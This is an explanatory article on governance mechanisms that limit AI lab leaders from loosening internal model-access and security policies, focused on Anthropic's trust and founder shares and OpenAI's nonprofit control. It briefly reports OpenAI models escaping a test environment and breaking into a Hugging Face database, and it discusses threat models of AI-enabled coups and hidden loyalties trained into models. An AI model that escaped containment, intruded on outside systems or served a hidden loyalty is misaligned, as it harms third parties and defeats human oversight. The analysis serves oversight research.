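# Mechanisms that stop AI lab leaders from rewriting internal access and security policies

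## What internal access policies are and who can change them

An AI company's internal access policy sets out which of its own people may access its models, who must approve that access, and what the company records when they use it. These policies matter most at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the few other companies that develop frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. Each of them has models that the public cannot use yet, and versions of its public models without the safeguards that customers get. The companies write their own access rules for these systems, and their leaders can usually rewrite those rules.

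Outsiders know little about the details of AI companies' internal access policies. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the research organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) repeatedly ran into a lack of public information on how companies use their own models. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) still found no standard procedure for reporting on internal deployments. Anyone who wants to know what an access policy looks like has to piece it together from security announcements, researchers' proposals and ordinary corporate practice.

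### What the rules cover

The most sensitive permission is to read or copy a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, and changing the policy later won't recover a copy that has left the company's network. *Frontier Model Security*, an early statement from Anthropic, describes the usual control, multi-party authorization. Nobody has standing access to the critical systems; an employee who needs access asks a coworker, gives a business reason and gets it for a limited time. Anthropic tightened its protections in May 2025 by activating ASL-3, a level on its own scale of safeguards. *Activating ASL3 Protections* reports more than 100 security controls, including two-party authorization for access to weights. The accompanying report also lists limits on egress bandwidth, the rate at which data can leave the network. Weights are huge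 files, so these limits make them slow to steal.

The common scale for this kind of protection comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, published by RAND, an American policy research institute. It defines five security levels. *Security*, a talk on the FAR.AI site, describes SL1 as enough to hold off amateurs, SL3 as aimed at cybercrime syndicates or insiders, and SL5 as meant for a company that is a nation state's priority target. RAND also advised companies to reduce the number of people authorized to access weights, and its *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the scale to research know-how. The scale ranks attackers, so it doesn't obviously cover an executive who changes the rules through proper procedure.

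Permission to run a model gives an employee less power than permission to copy it, but how much power depends on the version. Researchers work with "helpful-only" variants, which companies keep from the public because they comply with every request, including harmful ones. Stix and colleagues add that an employee who can freely set the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes whatever a user types, could tell the model to always act in that employee's interest. Their closest real example comes from a public product, xAI's Grok 3, whose system prompt for a time reportedly included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation.

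Permission to alter training has even wider effects, because training changes how a model behaves for everyone who uses it afterwards. Stix and colleagues say no employee should be able to run large unmonitored fine-tuning jobs (further training of an existing model), and they warn that the variants these jobs produce are hard to track. Compute, or processing power, determines how many copies of a model can work at once and for how long, so a quota on it is also an access rule, though people seldom call it one. OpenAI now has a system called Control Room which, according to Inc. Russia, lets the company track and stop the computing jobs that models run internally.

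A company can attach approvals and logs to each of these permissions. The internal usage policy that Stix and colleagues propose would give full access to selected, security-cleared staff and little or none to others, such as the sales team. Its technical controls would include authorizations that expire, audit logs and automatic lockouts after violations. In 2025 they cited evidence that companies did no internal monitoring, but that is out of date, at least for OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had been monitoring its internal coding agents for some time, and in the summer of 2026 it extended the monitoring to many more training and evaluation runs. The monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers, which is enough to give people a respectable reason to ask for exemptions.

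### Five layers, five sets of editors

The rules exist in several places. Suppose a company wants two people to approve any use of a certain unreleased model. The table shows that requirement at each level, from the corporate charter down to the identity system, the software that checks who is logging in and what the account may do. The entries describe common corporate practice, which varies by company.

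| Layer | What it would hold on the two-person requirement | Who normally edits it |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate charter | Nothing specific; perhaps a public purpose that directors must weigh | The board and the shareholders, by vote |
| Board resolution | An instruction to management to keep strong controls on unreleased models | The directors, by majority |
| Published framework | A general promise of multi-party approval | Executives, at some companies with the board's approval |
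| Internal standard | Which models need approval, which roles may give it, how long logs last | The head of security or a deputy |
| Identity system | A list of accounts, a setting for the second approver, a setting for logs | Administrators in the security or IT team |

Only the settings in the bottom row physically stop anyone. The rows above are instructions that people may or may not implement. The settings are also faster to change. An administrator can add an account to a list in a minute, and a board may never see that list, while a charter amendment needs votes and a filing with the state. Because the upper layers are so general, somebody can loosen the settings without contradicting anything written above them.

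The middle and lower layers can change quickly, as they did at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that in July, OpenAI models without guardrails escaped from a test environment and broke into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Within weeks, OpenAI had strengthened the isolation of research workloads and reduced standing privileges, the permissions an account holds all the time. On August 7, it determined that its upcoming model Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, and it added a requirement to monitor all use of Astra with tools. It also announced that it would revise its Preparedness Framework, the published document on how it handles severe risks.

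All of these changes tightened security. But OpenAI mentions no outside party whose consent it needed, and a company could use the same authority to loosen security, as Anthropic did in May 2025 when it amended a footnote to remove sophisticated insiders from the scope of its ASL-3 security standard.

### Why leaders are a different kind of insider

Companies design their insider controls to catch employees who break rules. If an engineer copies model weights without approval, a log records it, an alarm goes off and someone investigates. A chief executive can instead have the rule changed so that his own access is authorised, so alarms for unauthorised access will not go off.

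Two-person approval also works less well against a lab's leader, because the second person works for him, as does everyone who runs the security systems, directly or through other managers. Executives choose those people and decide whom they report to. Palazzolo and Efrati reported in *OpenAI CEO Shifts Responsibilities, Preps ‘Spud’ AI Model* that Sam Altman had given up direct oversight of OpenAI's safety and security teams to concentrate on raising capital and building data centres. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* described a later reshuffle, in which the chief research officer told staff by memo that the safety teams would now report to a vice-president for research and safety. In both cases the company's own executives changed who supervised these teams, though neither report suggests a sinister purpose and the earlier move took Altman further from the controls.

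By default, the remaining check is the reluctance of the people who have to carry out an order. An administrator who gets a strange request can refuse, ask for it in writing, tell a director or call a journalist. This is a real check, but it weakens as a leader needs fewer people to cooperate.

### The coup argument and the commoner worry

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research group Forethought by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, begins by observing that seizing a state has always required the cooperation of many people, including soldiers, officials and technicians. If enough of them refuse, the attempt fails. AI systems that could do their work would remove the need for their cooperation.

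They name three things that would make such a seizure easier. Developers could build AI systems to be loyal to an institution's leaders. Someone could train a hidden loyalty into systems that others, including armed forces, later adopt. And a few people could have exclusive access to AI with superior abilities in hacking, weapons research, persuasion or strategy. The leader of an AI company is well placed to do all three, but the access policy is an obstacle in each case. Exclusive, unobserved use requires an exemption from logs and approvals, and creating a hidden loyalty requires permission to alter training without review.

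The strength of the argument depends on three things nobody knows yet. AI would have to replace human cooperation in practice, including in the use of force. The conspirators' lead would have to last, since exclusive access is much less useful if a rival company or the government has a comparable model. And they would have to stay unobserved long enough to act. Stix and colleagues make this danger one of their two main threat scenarios and propose "coup evaluations" to test whether a model could and would help. They present these evaluations as a new idea that needs further research, so there are no measurements to rely on.

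The premise of exclusive access is less speculative. Stix and colleagues describe possible arrangements ranging from a model open to the whole company to one that only the chief executive may use. In November 2026 Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* relayed an Axios report that insiders at both companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Those in favour have safety in mind, but this would also lengthen the period in which only a small group has access to the best system, which is the condition Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar fear.

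Most people who distrust AI executives have the more ordinary worry that commercial haste weakens security. The same Axios report, as relayed in Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*, cites multiple employees who worry that executives will choose profit over safety. NBC Los Angeles' *AI research takes a backseat to profits*, a CNBC story, had already quoted industry experts in 2025 on the shortcuts companies were taking in safety tests. This evidence is largely anonymous or secondhand, and it concerns releases and testing much more than access permissions. There is also evidence against the worry, since OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in 2026 to strengthen its safeguards, and Anthropic, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, delayed the initial training of a recent model to improve security.

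Even so, the mechanism is plausible. Requiring a second approver slows work, and logging uses compute. OpenAI says its stricter isolation was very expensive and delayed its research. A leader under pressure from competitors can cut these safeguards without any bad intent.

Requiring a hurried leader to announce the change might be enough to make him reconsider, since he has little reason to hide it. A leader with a plot calls for a different remedy, because he would conceal the change and would not much mind the embarrassment of being found out if it happened late enough.

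### A test case and five questions

Suppose a chief executive orders that he and two colleagues may use an unreleased model without usage logs or a second approver. Within an afternoon, the head of security amends the internal standard, and an administrator creates a group with three accounts, exempts it from logging and turns off the approval requirement.

The weights stay where they are, no model is released to the public, and nobody has broken into anything. The charter is unchanged, and the published framework may well remain accurate if it describes the company's controls only in general terms. The executive might have a decent reason, such as using the model on a confidential acquisition and not wanting the staff who read the logs to learn of it. Or he may be doing what Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe. Outsiders could not tell which, and without logs, people inside the company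 would struggle to as well.

Five questions bring out what any proposed safeguard would do about this order:

- Who can change the rule?
- Whose consent do they need?
- Who is told?
- How soon?
- What follows a breach?

Without a special safeguard, the chief executive can change an access rule without anyone's consent, as long as two or three subordinates carry out the order. Those subordinates learn of the change at once, but directors, other staff and the public may never hear of it. The resulting access doesn't breach the policy, because the order has authorized it.

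Proposals differ on which of these answers to change, and their proponents fall roughly into five camps. Anthropic and OpenAI rely partly on corporate structure: Anthropic has a trust with no financial stake that elects a majority of its board, and OpenAI has a nonprofit whose board includes a safety and security committee. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* favours publication, as do the lawmakers behind the transparency statutes in California and New York. A third camp wants someone outside the leader's command to hold an asset or inspect the records. Stix and colleagues lean this way, suggesting an external oversight board and resident inspectors like those at nuclear plants. For high-stakes cases they also move toward the fourth camp's answer, state-backed rules, with a government agency that could veto certain access decisions. The fifth camp would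 leave the matter to the leaders' discretion. Its most prominent adherent is President Trump, who in September 2026 signed a voluntary accord with six technology companies, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) summarises as corporate self-policing. The accord provides for an external auditor and a board committee but, as Kumari points out in *US AI accord*, no government-appointed auditor or common method of testing. An executive who rewrote his own permissions would not trigger the technical controls she describes, which are meant to keep models from misbehaving.

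## Public benefit law and Anthropic's trust as limits on leaders

A company's board of directors can dismiss its chief executive. People who want to bind AI leaders through corporate structure rely on this power. If the directors don't owe their seats to the chief executive, and the law lets them put something ahead of profit, they have both the power and a reason to cancel a dangerous order. Anthropic is organised this way. It is a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public benefit, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) elects a majority of its board.

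The case for relying on directors is stronger than boards' deference to founders may suggest. Directors can ask for internal records and question employees today, whereas a government inspector would first need a statute. A list of forbidden changes to an access policy would miss some, but a director who hears of an odd exemption can object to it even if it isn't listed. Directors may also have much of their effect before any vote, since an executive who expects awkward questions about an exemption may decide he doesn't need it. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic presents the trust as a way to give directors the right accountability and incentives for decisions whose consequences reach far beyond the company.

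### The duty to balance

Delaware, where most large listed American companies are incorporated, created the public benefit corporation (PBC) in 2013. Section 362 of its General Corporation Law requires a PBC to name a specific public benefit in its charter. Anthropic's stated benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Under section 365, directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and the stated benefit.

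The statute doesn't say how to weigh these interests, and its standard for directors is lenient. A balancing decision satisfies their duties if it is informed and disinterested and if a person of ordinary, sound judgment could have approved it. If Anthropic's board heard the arguments on both sides and then agreed to drop the second approver for access to an unreleased model because the requirement was slowing research, a court would probably let the decision stand. An exemption for the chief executive's own unlogged use would be harder to defend because he has a personal interest in it, but a chief executive who wanted one would have no reason to bring it to the board.

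Section 367 limits who can sue over how directors strike the balance. According to CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?*, a Reuters explainer, plaintiffs must be shareholders who own, alone or together, at least 2% of the stock or, at listed companies, stock worth at least $2 million. Anthropic's listing therefore greatly lowered the threshold. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, 2% of the company would be worth $30 billion, while $2 million is about 24,100 shares at the $83 offering price. Someone harmed by a misused model can't sue on this ground unless they meet the stock requirement.

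A shareholder also has to find out about a change before suing over it. Delaware law requires PBCs to report on their mission at least once every two years but does not require an independent audit, and a report on a mission this broad could easily omit a change to three people's login permissions. The most promising plaintiff is probably an employee who owns enough stock to sue and knows something about the security systems.

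Nobody knows how a court would rule in such a case. CNA reports that very few rulings guide the application of PBC law, and that Etsy, the online marketplace, gave legal uncertainty as one reason for not converting to a PBC in 2017. In the one recent ruling CNA describes, a Delaware judge held earlier in 2026 that a PBC up for sale does not have to get the highest reasonable price. That gives directors more room to favour a mission over investors, but leaves open whether a judge would ever make them do so.

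For now, the law mainly protects a board that already wants to be careful. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports Anthropic's warning to investors that its public purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities at their expense. This matters for the ordinary worry about commercial haste, because the board can accept slow approvals and fund expensive monitoring without much fear of a shareholder suit. However, the law gives the same protection to directors who prefer speed.

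### Who chooses the directors

The board of a public benefit corporation (PBC) has a mission, but ordinary stockholders still choose its members. Anthropic created its trust to address that weakness. When it closed its Series C funding round in 2023, the company created a special class of stock, Class T, that only the trust can hold. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), which presents the legal scholar John Morley's account and defence of the design, explains that this stock lets the trustees elect a gradually increasing number of directors. Class T stock thus lets people who gain nothing from a rise in Anthropic's share price choose most of the board. Morley calls the trust the company's main innovation on the basic PBC form.

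The trust is designed to have five trustees with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so on paper neither the chief executive nor the investors choose them. The global health leader Neil "Buddy" Shah chairs the trust, and Anthropic has announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve. After going through Anthropic's share prospectus on his blog thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks more like a body for good governance than one for AI safety. This matters for access policy because a trustee who knows corporate boards well may choose directors who are excellent in other ways but don't know what to ask about audit logs.

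The trust took nearly three years to get a majority on Anthropic's board, then lost that majority within weeks. According to Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics who has followed the arrangement, Anthropic had promised a trust-elected majority by September 2027. The company announced one early, on April 14, 2026, when the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. In May, another of the trust's directors, Jay Kreps, the chief executive of the software company Confluent, resigned from the board.

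His seat was still empty on October 7, when *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, set out who had elected each director. Common shareholders had elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, the chief executive and the president. Preferred shareholders had elected Yasmin Razavi. The trust had elected Narasimhan, the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and, by process of elimination, the former White House official Chris Liddell. Under the charter at the time, the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest, so Dario Amodei would normally have decided the matter if the trust's three directors disagreed with the other three. Kingston answered "Kinda" to the question of whether the trust really elected a majority.

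The charter also required Anthropic to notify the trustees before it transferred a sufficiently capable model or before a majority of its shares changed hands. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an analysis of an earlier version of the charter, put the notice period for the change in share ownership at five calendar days. The notice about models is the closest the charter comes to a rule on access, but it covers only a model leaving the company, not a change in who may use the model inside.

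### The agreement that outsiders couldn't read

The trustees' powers also depend on the trust agreement. As of October 2026, neither it nor a separate voting agreement was public. The charter leads loops to infer that the trust is a party to the voting agreement, which might require the trust to appoint directors in certain ways or might be harmless.

Zach Stein-Perlman, a persistent critic of the trust, wrote in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that the trust is meant to act against people with enormous financial incentives, which is hard even with good drafting. He worried that the trust agreement could leave the trustees powerless in practice even if nobody meant to sabotage them. More seriously, he feared that anyone who read the agreement would see at once that the trustees had no real power. He later studied Anthropic's charter and concluded, in *Anthropic's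 Certificate of Incorporation* on his blog ailabwatch, that most of the power Anthropic and its stockholders have over the trust probably comes from the agreement, which he had not seen, and especially from their power to "enforce" it.

In 2023 Anthropic acknowledged that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. It called this a failsafe, justified by the experimental nature of the design. The failsafe is reasonable because self-electing trustees could go badly wrong, and somebody has to be able to remove them. In June, Fortune (2026) covered an academic paper comparing Anthropic with OpenAI under the label "kill switch". The paper judged Anthropic's model to be the better one, but not a solution to the underlying tension between mission and money.

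The failsafe is easier to defend than the secrecy. It could be a sensible emergency measure or an easy way around the trustees, depending almost entirely on the size of the supermajority and who counts towards it. Anthropic could have answered Stein-Perlman by publishing the size of the supermajority. loops asked the company to publish both agreements and thought the stock market listing might make them public.

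### The founders' share

The listing changed the structure again. Anthropic (2026) announced on November 20 that its initial public offering had closed, one day after its shares began trading on Nasdaq. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, describes five classes of common stock, and *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed a week later, kept the same design.

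| Class | Main holders | Voting rights | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors; the founders also own some | One vote per share on general matters | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The LTBT | Electing and removing the Class T directors, who make up a majority of the board | None |
| F | Founder LLC, a company whose members are the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors | None |
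| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |

On general matters, the Class F share carries 501 votes for every 499 that the other shares carry, so selling more stock to the public doesn't dilute its voting power. The founders need little stock of their own to keep this majority. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists holdings for the seven founders that total about 1.7 billion shares, roughly 9% of the company at its offering valuation.

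The seven founders each have one vote on how to use the Class F share. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, a Barron's article, reports that four of them can decide any ordinary issue. If the founders can't form a majority, the share's votes generally follow those of the Class A holders, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, an account of the final prospectus. Each founder keeps that vote until they have sold or given away 98% of the stock they held at the offering.

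Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, traces parts of the design to Zuckerberg's and Musk's companies and to the New York Times. Musk's SpaceX offering concentrated power in one person, but the Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, a Reuters report, notes that Anthropic's plan spreads it over a close-knit group. The group left OpenAI together in 2020, has stayed united since and includes two siblings. Its seven members have cared about AI safety for years and might well stop one of their number from doing something terrible, but their closeness might also lead them to give that person the benefit of the doubt for longer than strangers would.

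Anthropic justifies founder control by arguing that its seven founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The structure does protect them from investors. Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that bought about $26 billion of Class N stock alongside the offering, and that stock gave them almost no votes. On the day trading began, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as it needed to be confident that its systems were safe. In a statement that day, carried by Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, he also promised that the company would not bend to business or political pressure.

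This is a good safeguard against shareholders pushing a careful leader into carelessness, but a poor one against the leader himself loosening the rules, because the votes that protect his judgment from investors also make it harder for anyone else to overrule him. It also doesn't remove the founders' own financial incentives. Each founder holds stock worth about $20 billion at the offering price, although they have made non-binding pledges to give away 80% of their shares.

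### Can the founders overrule the trust?

loops and Mowshowitz seem to disagree about whether the trust can be overruled. loops found no provision in the charter that would let other shareholders override it. Class T stock could become ordinary stock only if the trust and a supermajority of several other classes agreed, so any mechanism for dismantling the trust had to be in the trust agreement. Stein-Perlman had read an earlier version in much the same way and remarked that his reading "seems crazy". But Mowshowitz lists among his main conclusions from the S-1 that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

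loops and Mowshowitz were writing about different charters. loops described the company before the offering and predicted that Anthropic would amend the charter again just before the offering closed, giving the founders special voting rights. Mowshowitz described the structure that amendment created. Other accounts of the filings fit his reading. Anthropic wrote on the cover of the registration statement that the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove the Class T directors. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, describes the employees' Class E stock as carrying a vote on specified protections. According to Libnanews, the Class T arrangement has its own conditions for amendment.

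Since the offering, the founders and employees can probably override the trust if they act together, though this rests on one commentator's reading of a long legal document. The trustees are much safer if an override takes three-quarters of the employees' votes than if it takes a bare majority, which popular founders could probably get.

Requiring employees' consent could be a useful second check because they know more about what happens inside the company than any trustee, and a leader who had to ask thousands of them for support would struggle to keep the reasons secret. But their votes are not equal. Mowshowitz says Class E stock is allocated almost entirely in proportion to the shares that employees have pledged to charity. This favours people with a lot of stock to pledge, presumably senior or early staff, many of whom the founders hired.

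Mowshowitz also calls one of the trust's board seats "trickier" than the others. Anthropic's board had seven members in October, so the trust's four seats gave it a majority of one. Any condition on how it fills one of those seats could therefore deprive it of control.

Class E expires when Class F does, which could take a long time. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, the company takes back the Class F share without payment after a further 450 days. The trust keeps its right to appoint directors. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, another Reuters report, adds that the board would then divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, which makes hostile takeovers harder. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic at that point. Until then, the people whose conduct the trust might most need to check could override it.

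### Approving changes to the safety policy

The Responsible Scaling Policy is Anthropic's published document on how it handles severe risks. Under the 2025 versions, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes to the policy, and the board approved them in consultation with the trust. Anthropic also committed to publishing any new version before it took effect.

Consultation gives the trustees a chance to object. If the board goes ahead anyway, they can only replace directors, which is a drastic response to a disagreement over a minor change. The procedure was in force in May 2025, when Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the scope of its ASL-3 security standard, so requiring board approval evidently doesn't guarantee that policies won't be loosened. The trustees may have gained a somewhat stronger role in safety oversight since. According to *The Filing*,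 a thesythesis.ai blog post about Anthropic's confidential filing of June 2026, they can request an outside review of the company's risk reports. Such a review could reveal a weakened control, but it wouldn't by itself let them block a change. As Popular AI and Libnanews describe the later public prospectus, the trustees appoint directors and give advice but have no authority over strategy or daily management. A right to veto changes to the safety policy would be hard to reconcile with that description.

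The procedure also protects only the published policy. The head of security can normally change the internal standard and the settings beneath it without asking the board.

### The order for unlogged access

Suppose Anthropic's chief executive gives the order in the test case, allowing him and two colleagues to use an unreleased model without logs or a second approver. He wouldn't need the trust's consent, because the trustees don't manage the company. The charter's general purpose doesn't forbid the order, and the notice requirement in the charter of October 2026 wouldn't apply because the model stays where it is. The access would start the same day, and the directors wouldn't learn of it unless an internal rule required someone to tell them.

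The structure starts to help once an administrator is uneasy enough to contact a director. The natural people to approach are Narasimhan and Liddell, who make up the board's safety and risk committee. The directors can demand an explanation, order the security team to restore the logs and, if the chief executive resists, dismiss him by majority vote. The law protects them in doing so even if the share price collapses. If some of the Class T directors side with the chief executive, the trust can remove them and appoint others, though it can't dismiss him directly, as NDTV Profit points out.

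He would have some defences. If his two colleagues are co-founders, the three have three of the seven votes in Founder LLC and need only one more to control the Class F share. The share would let them choose the directors whom the trust doesn't elect and, if Mowshowitz is right, ask the employees to help them overrule the trust. That campaign would be public, and he would have to explain to his own staff why he wanted to use the model without a record. A leader protecting a confidential acquisition might manage that, but one planning a coup would probably prefer to give up the exemption or finish before anyone could call a vote.

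A lawsuit would come even later. A shareholder with $2 million of stock could argue that the board had failed to balance the public's interests, but the directors could truthfully reply that they had never made a decision about the exemption. The plaintiff would then have to argue that the directors had breached a separate duty to monitor the company. Nobody could reconstruct what the three had done with the model, because the order had switched off the logs.

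Anthropic's directors can reverse the order, and the trust gives them more independence from the chief executive than most boards have. But they have to hear about the order first, so almost everything here depends on whether that uneasy administrator tells them.

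## Nonprofit control at OpenAI as a limit on leaders

OpenAI negotiated much of its present structure with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, whereas Anthropic designed its trust itself. The attorneys general have OpenAI's promises in writing and can go to court to enforce them, so OpenAI's leaders must answer to officials outside the company.

### What the two states negotiated

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. It later added a for-profit arm, and in 2024 it proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), attorneys general Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California pressed OpenAI to drop that plan. Under the restructuring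 OpenAI completed on October 28, 2025, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the business, a public benefit corporation (PBC) called OpenAI Group.

The Foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion at the time, slightly less than Microsoft's, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. The Foundation controls the company through a special class of stock, Class N, which lets it choose the directors regardless of the size of its stake.

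The arrangement is stricter than ordinary PBC law, which has directors balance profit against the public benefit. OpenAI's directors may not consider profit at all when they decide a safety or security issue. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can stop a release. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, and OpenAI's beneficiaries are all of humanity, so enforcement doesn't depend on a shareholder with enough stock to sue.

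Lawrence Cunningham, who runs a corporate governance centre at the University of Delaware, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he liked seeing the PBC form used in this way (*How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company*). Jennings's spokesman told the newspaper that states seldom intervene in a corporate charter, and that when they do, it usually involves a nonprofit hospital.

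### The memorandum, clause by clause

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is the fullest public statement of the terms. Jennings secured most of the same commitments in her own statement of no objection. The table lists the most relevant clauses and how each would affect a change to the company's internal rules on who may use its models.

| Clause | What OpenAI agreed to | Effect on a change to access rules |
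|---|---|---|
| 2 | The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them | The Foundation could replace directors who tolerate a bad change |
| 7 | The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, its governance guidelines or the rights of Class N stock, to sell material assets, or to create most kinds of new stock that vote on directors | None, unless the governance guidelines happen to cover access |
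| 8 | The company's directors consider only the mission on safety and security issues | Profit can't justify the change, if it reaches the board |
| 9 | A contract gives the SSC an effective approval right over the company's safety and security actions | Unclear, because the contract isn't public |
| 10 | The SSC's chair stays off the company's board but attends its meetings and receives its directors' information | Helpful only if the directors hear of the change |
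| 11 | The SSC can require mitigation measures, up to halting a release; the attorney general gets advance notice of material changes to its authority | The SSC could demand that the company restore the old controls |
| 19 | The Foundation gives the attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission, weaker Class N rights or a headquarters outside California | None |
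| 27 | Both parties must agree in writing to end the memorandum | None directly, but it protects the other clauses |

Under clause 27, OpenAI's leaders can't end the memorandum without the attorney general's consent, even if both boards vote to end it. However, the Foundation could give up its Class N stock, which would also end its powers under clauses 2 and 7. If that amounted to a change of control, the Foundation would have to notify the attorney general three weeks ahead. He would then have time to go to court, but he couldn't block the change himself.

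Clause 2 describes the Foundation's power to appoint directors as "sole", but doesn't use that word for its power to remove them. Other shareholders may therefore have some power to remove directors too.

Clause 8 requires directors to consider only the mission. A chief executive who exempts himself from logging is acting as a manager, so this duty starts to matter only when somebody brings the exemption to the board. Even then, the mission is broad enough to support opposite conclusions. A director could vote to drop slow approvals, arguing that they help a less careful competitor get ahead and that this would be worse for humanity.

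The biggest gap is in the notice provisions. They cover the mission, control of the company and the SSC's authority, but not the internal access and security rules that the company's supervisors oversee. For example, OpenAI must notify California before it moves its headquarters to Nevada, but it can let three people use an unreleased model without logs and without notifying anyone. The gap is understandable because the officials' usual concern is that someone will take a charity's assets.

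Clause 18 partly compensates by requiring senior managers to be available to meet Attorney General Bonta's office every quarter and OpenAI to give the office timely information about its operations. Bonta's staff could use those meetings to ask who has unlogged access, but OpenAI has no explicit duty to raise the subject.

### Would the safety committee have to approve the change?

Under clause 9, the SSC oversees "safety and security processes and practices" in developing and deploying models. On a plain reading, that includes policies on access and logging, even for unreleased models, since these are still in development. The committee's chair, Carnegie Mellon University computer scientist Zico Kolter, has described its remit broadly, telling the Associated Press that it covered "the entire swath of safety and security issues" that arise with very widely used AI systems (Fortune, 2025).

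But the same clause ties the approval right to the committee's practice before the restructuring, and that practice seems to have centred on releases. When OpenAI made the SSC an independent board committee in September 2024, it said that company leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases, and that the committee, along with the full board, could delay a launch. Nothing in that description suggests that the head of security needed the committee's approval to change a list of accounts.

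A committee of part-time directors can't approve every change a security team makes, so there must also be a threshold for which changes need its approval. The contract may set one, but Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed the restructuring, points out that OpenAI has published neither the contract nor its own interpretation of "safety and security". The clause is probably broad enough for the SSC to step in once it learns of an exemption for the chief executive. The contract is less likely to require anyone to get the SSC's approval before making the exemption.

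If company leaders still do the briefing, the chief executive who ordered the exemption, or people who work for him, would be responsible for reporting it. Kolter receives whatever information the company's directors receive, but they might not be told about the exemption. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. OpenAI has also dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks and might have noticed such a change. The OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) reports that other groups took over the team's duties.

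The SSC had no known involvement in OpenAI's handling of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face until after the attack became public. On June 27, OpenAI's responders connected suspicious activity by AI agents to a cyber evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the SSC about this or earlier failures to contain the models. After the attack became public, OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that the SSC would oversee its review of the incident.

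The Foundation can already fix the staffing problem. Clause 13 requires the company to provide, free of charge, the personnel and resources that the Foundation reasonably needs. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. One security engineer who worked for the committee and could see every change to the access lists would probably help more than another clause in the memorandum.

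### The first year

The best evidence that the SSC uses its powers comes from Kolter's testimony in May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. He said the committee had twice formally requested that models be delayed, that its requests for more information had held up other models, and that it had met no pushback. His account, which Not For Private Gain quotes from the transcript, doesn't identify the delayed models or the reasons for the delays.

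All of these interventions concerned releases, where people know from the launch date that a decision is coming. An exemption from logging can be granted without that notice. Halting a release could even make a leader's private access more valuable, because the public and other companies would wait longer for a model the leader was already using.

The membership of the two boards has changed less than the structure might suggest. For most of the first year, Kolter was the only Foundation director who didn't also sit on the company's board. In July 2026, OpenAI added David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY to both boards (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). Each runs a company that is an OpenAI customer.

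Clause 14 gave OpenAI one year to add a second director who served only on the Foundation's board. OpenAI did so on September 9, about six weeks before the deadline, by appointing Paul Christiano. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the first year, calls this the bare minimum, since nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still sit on both boards.

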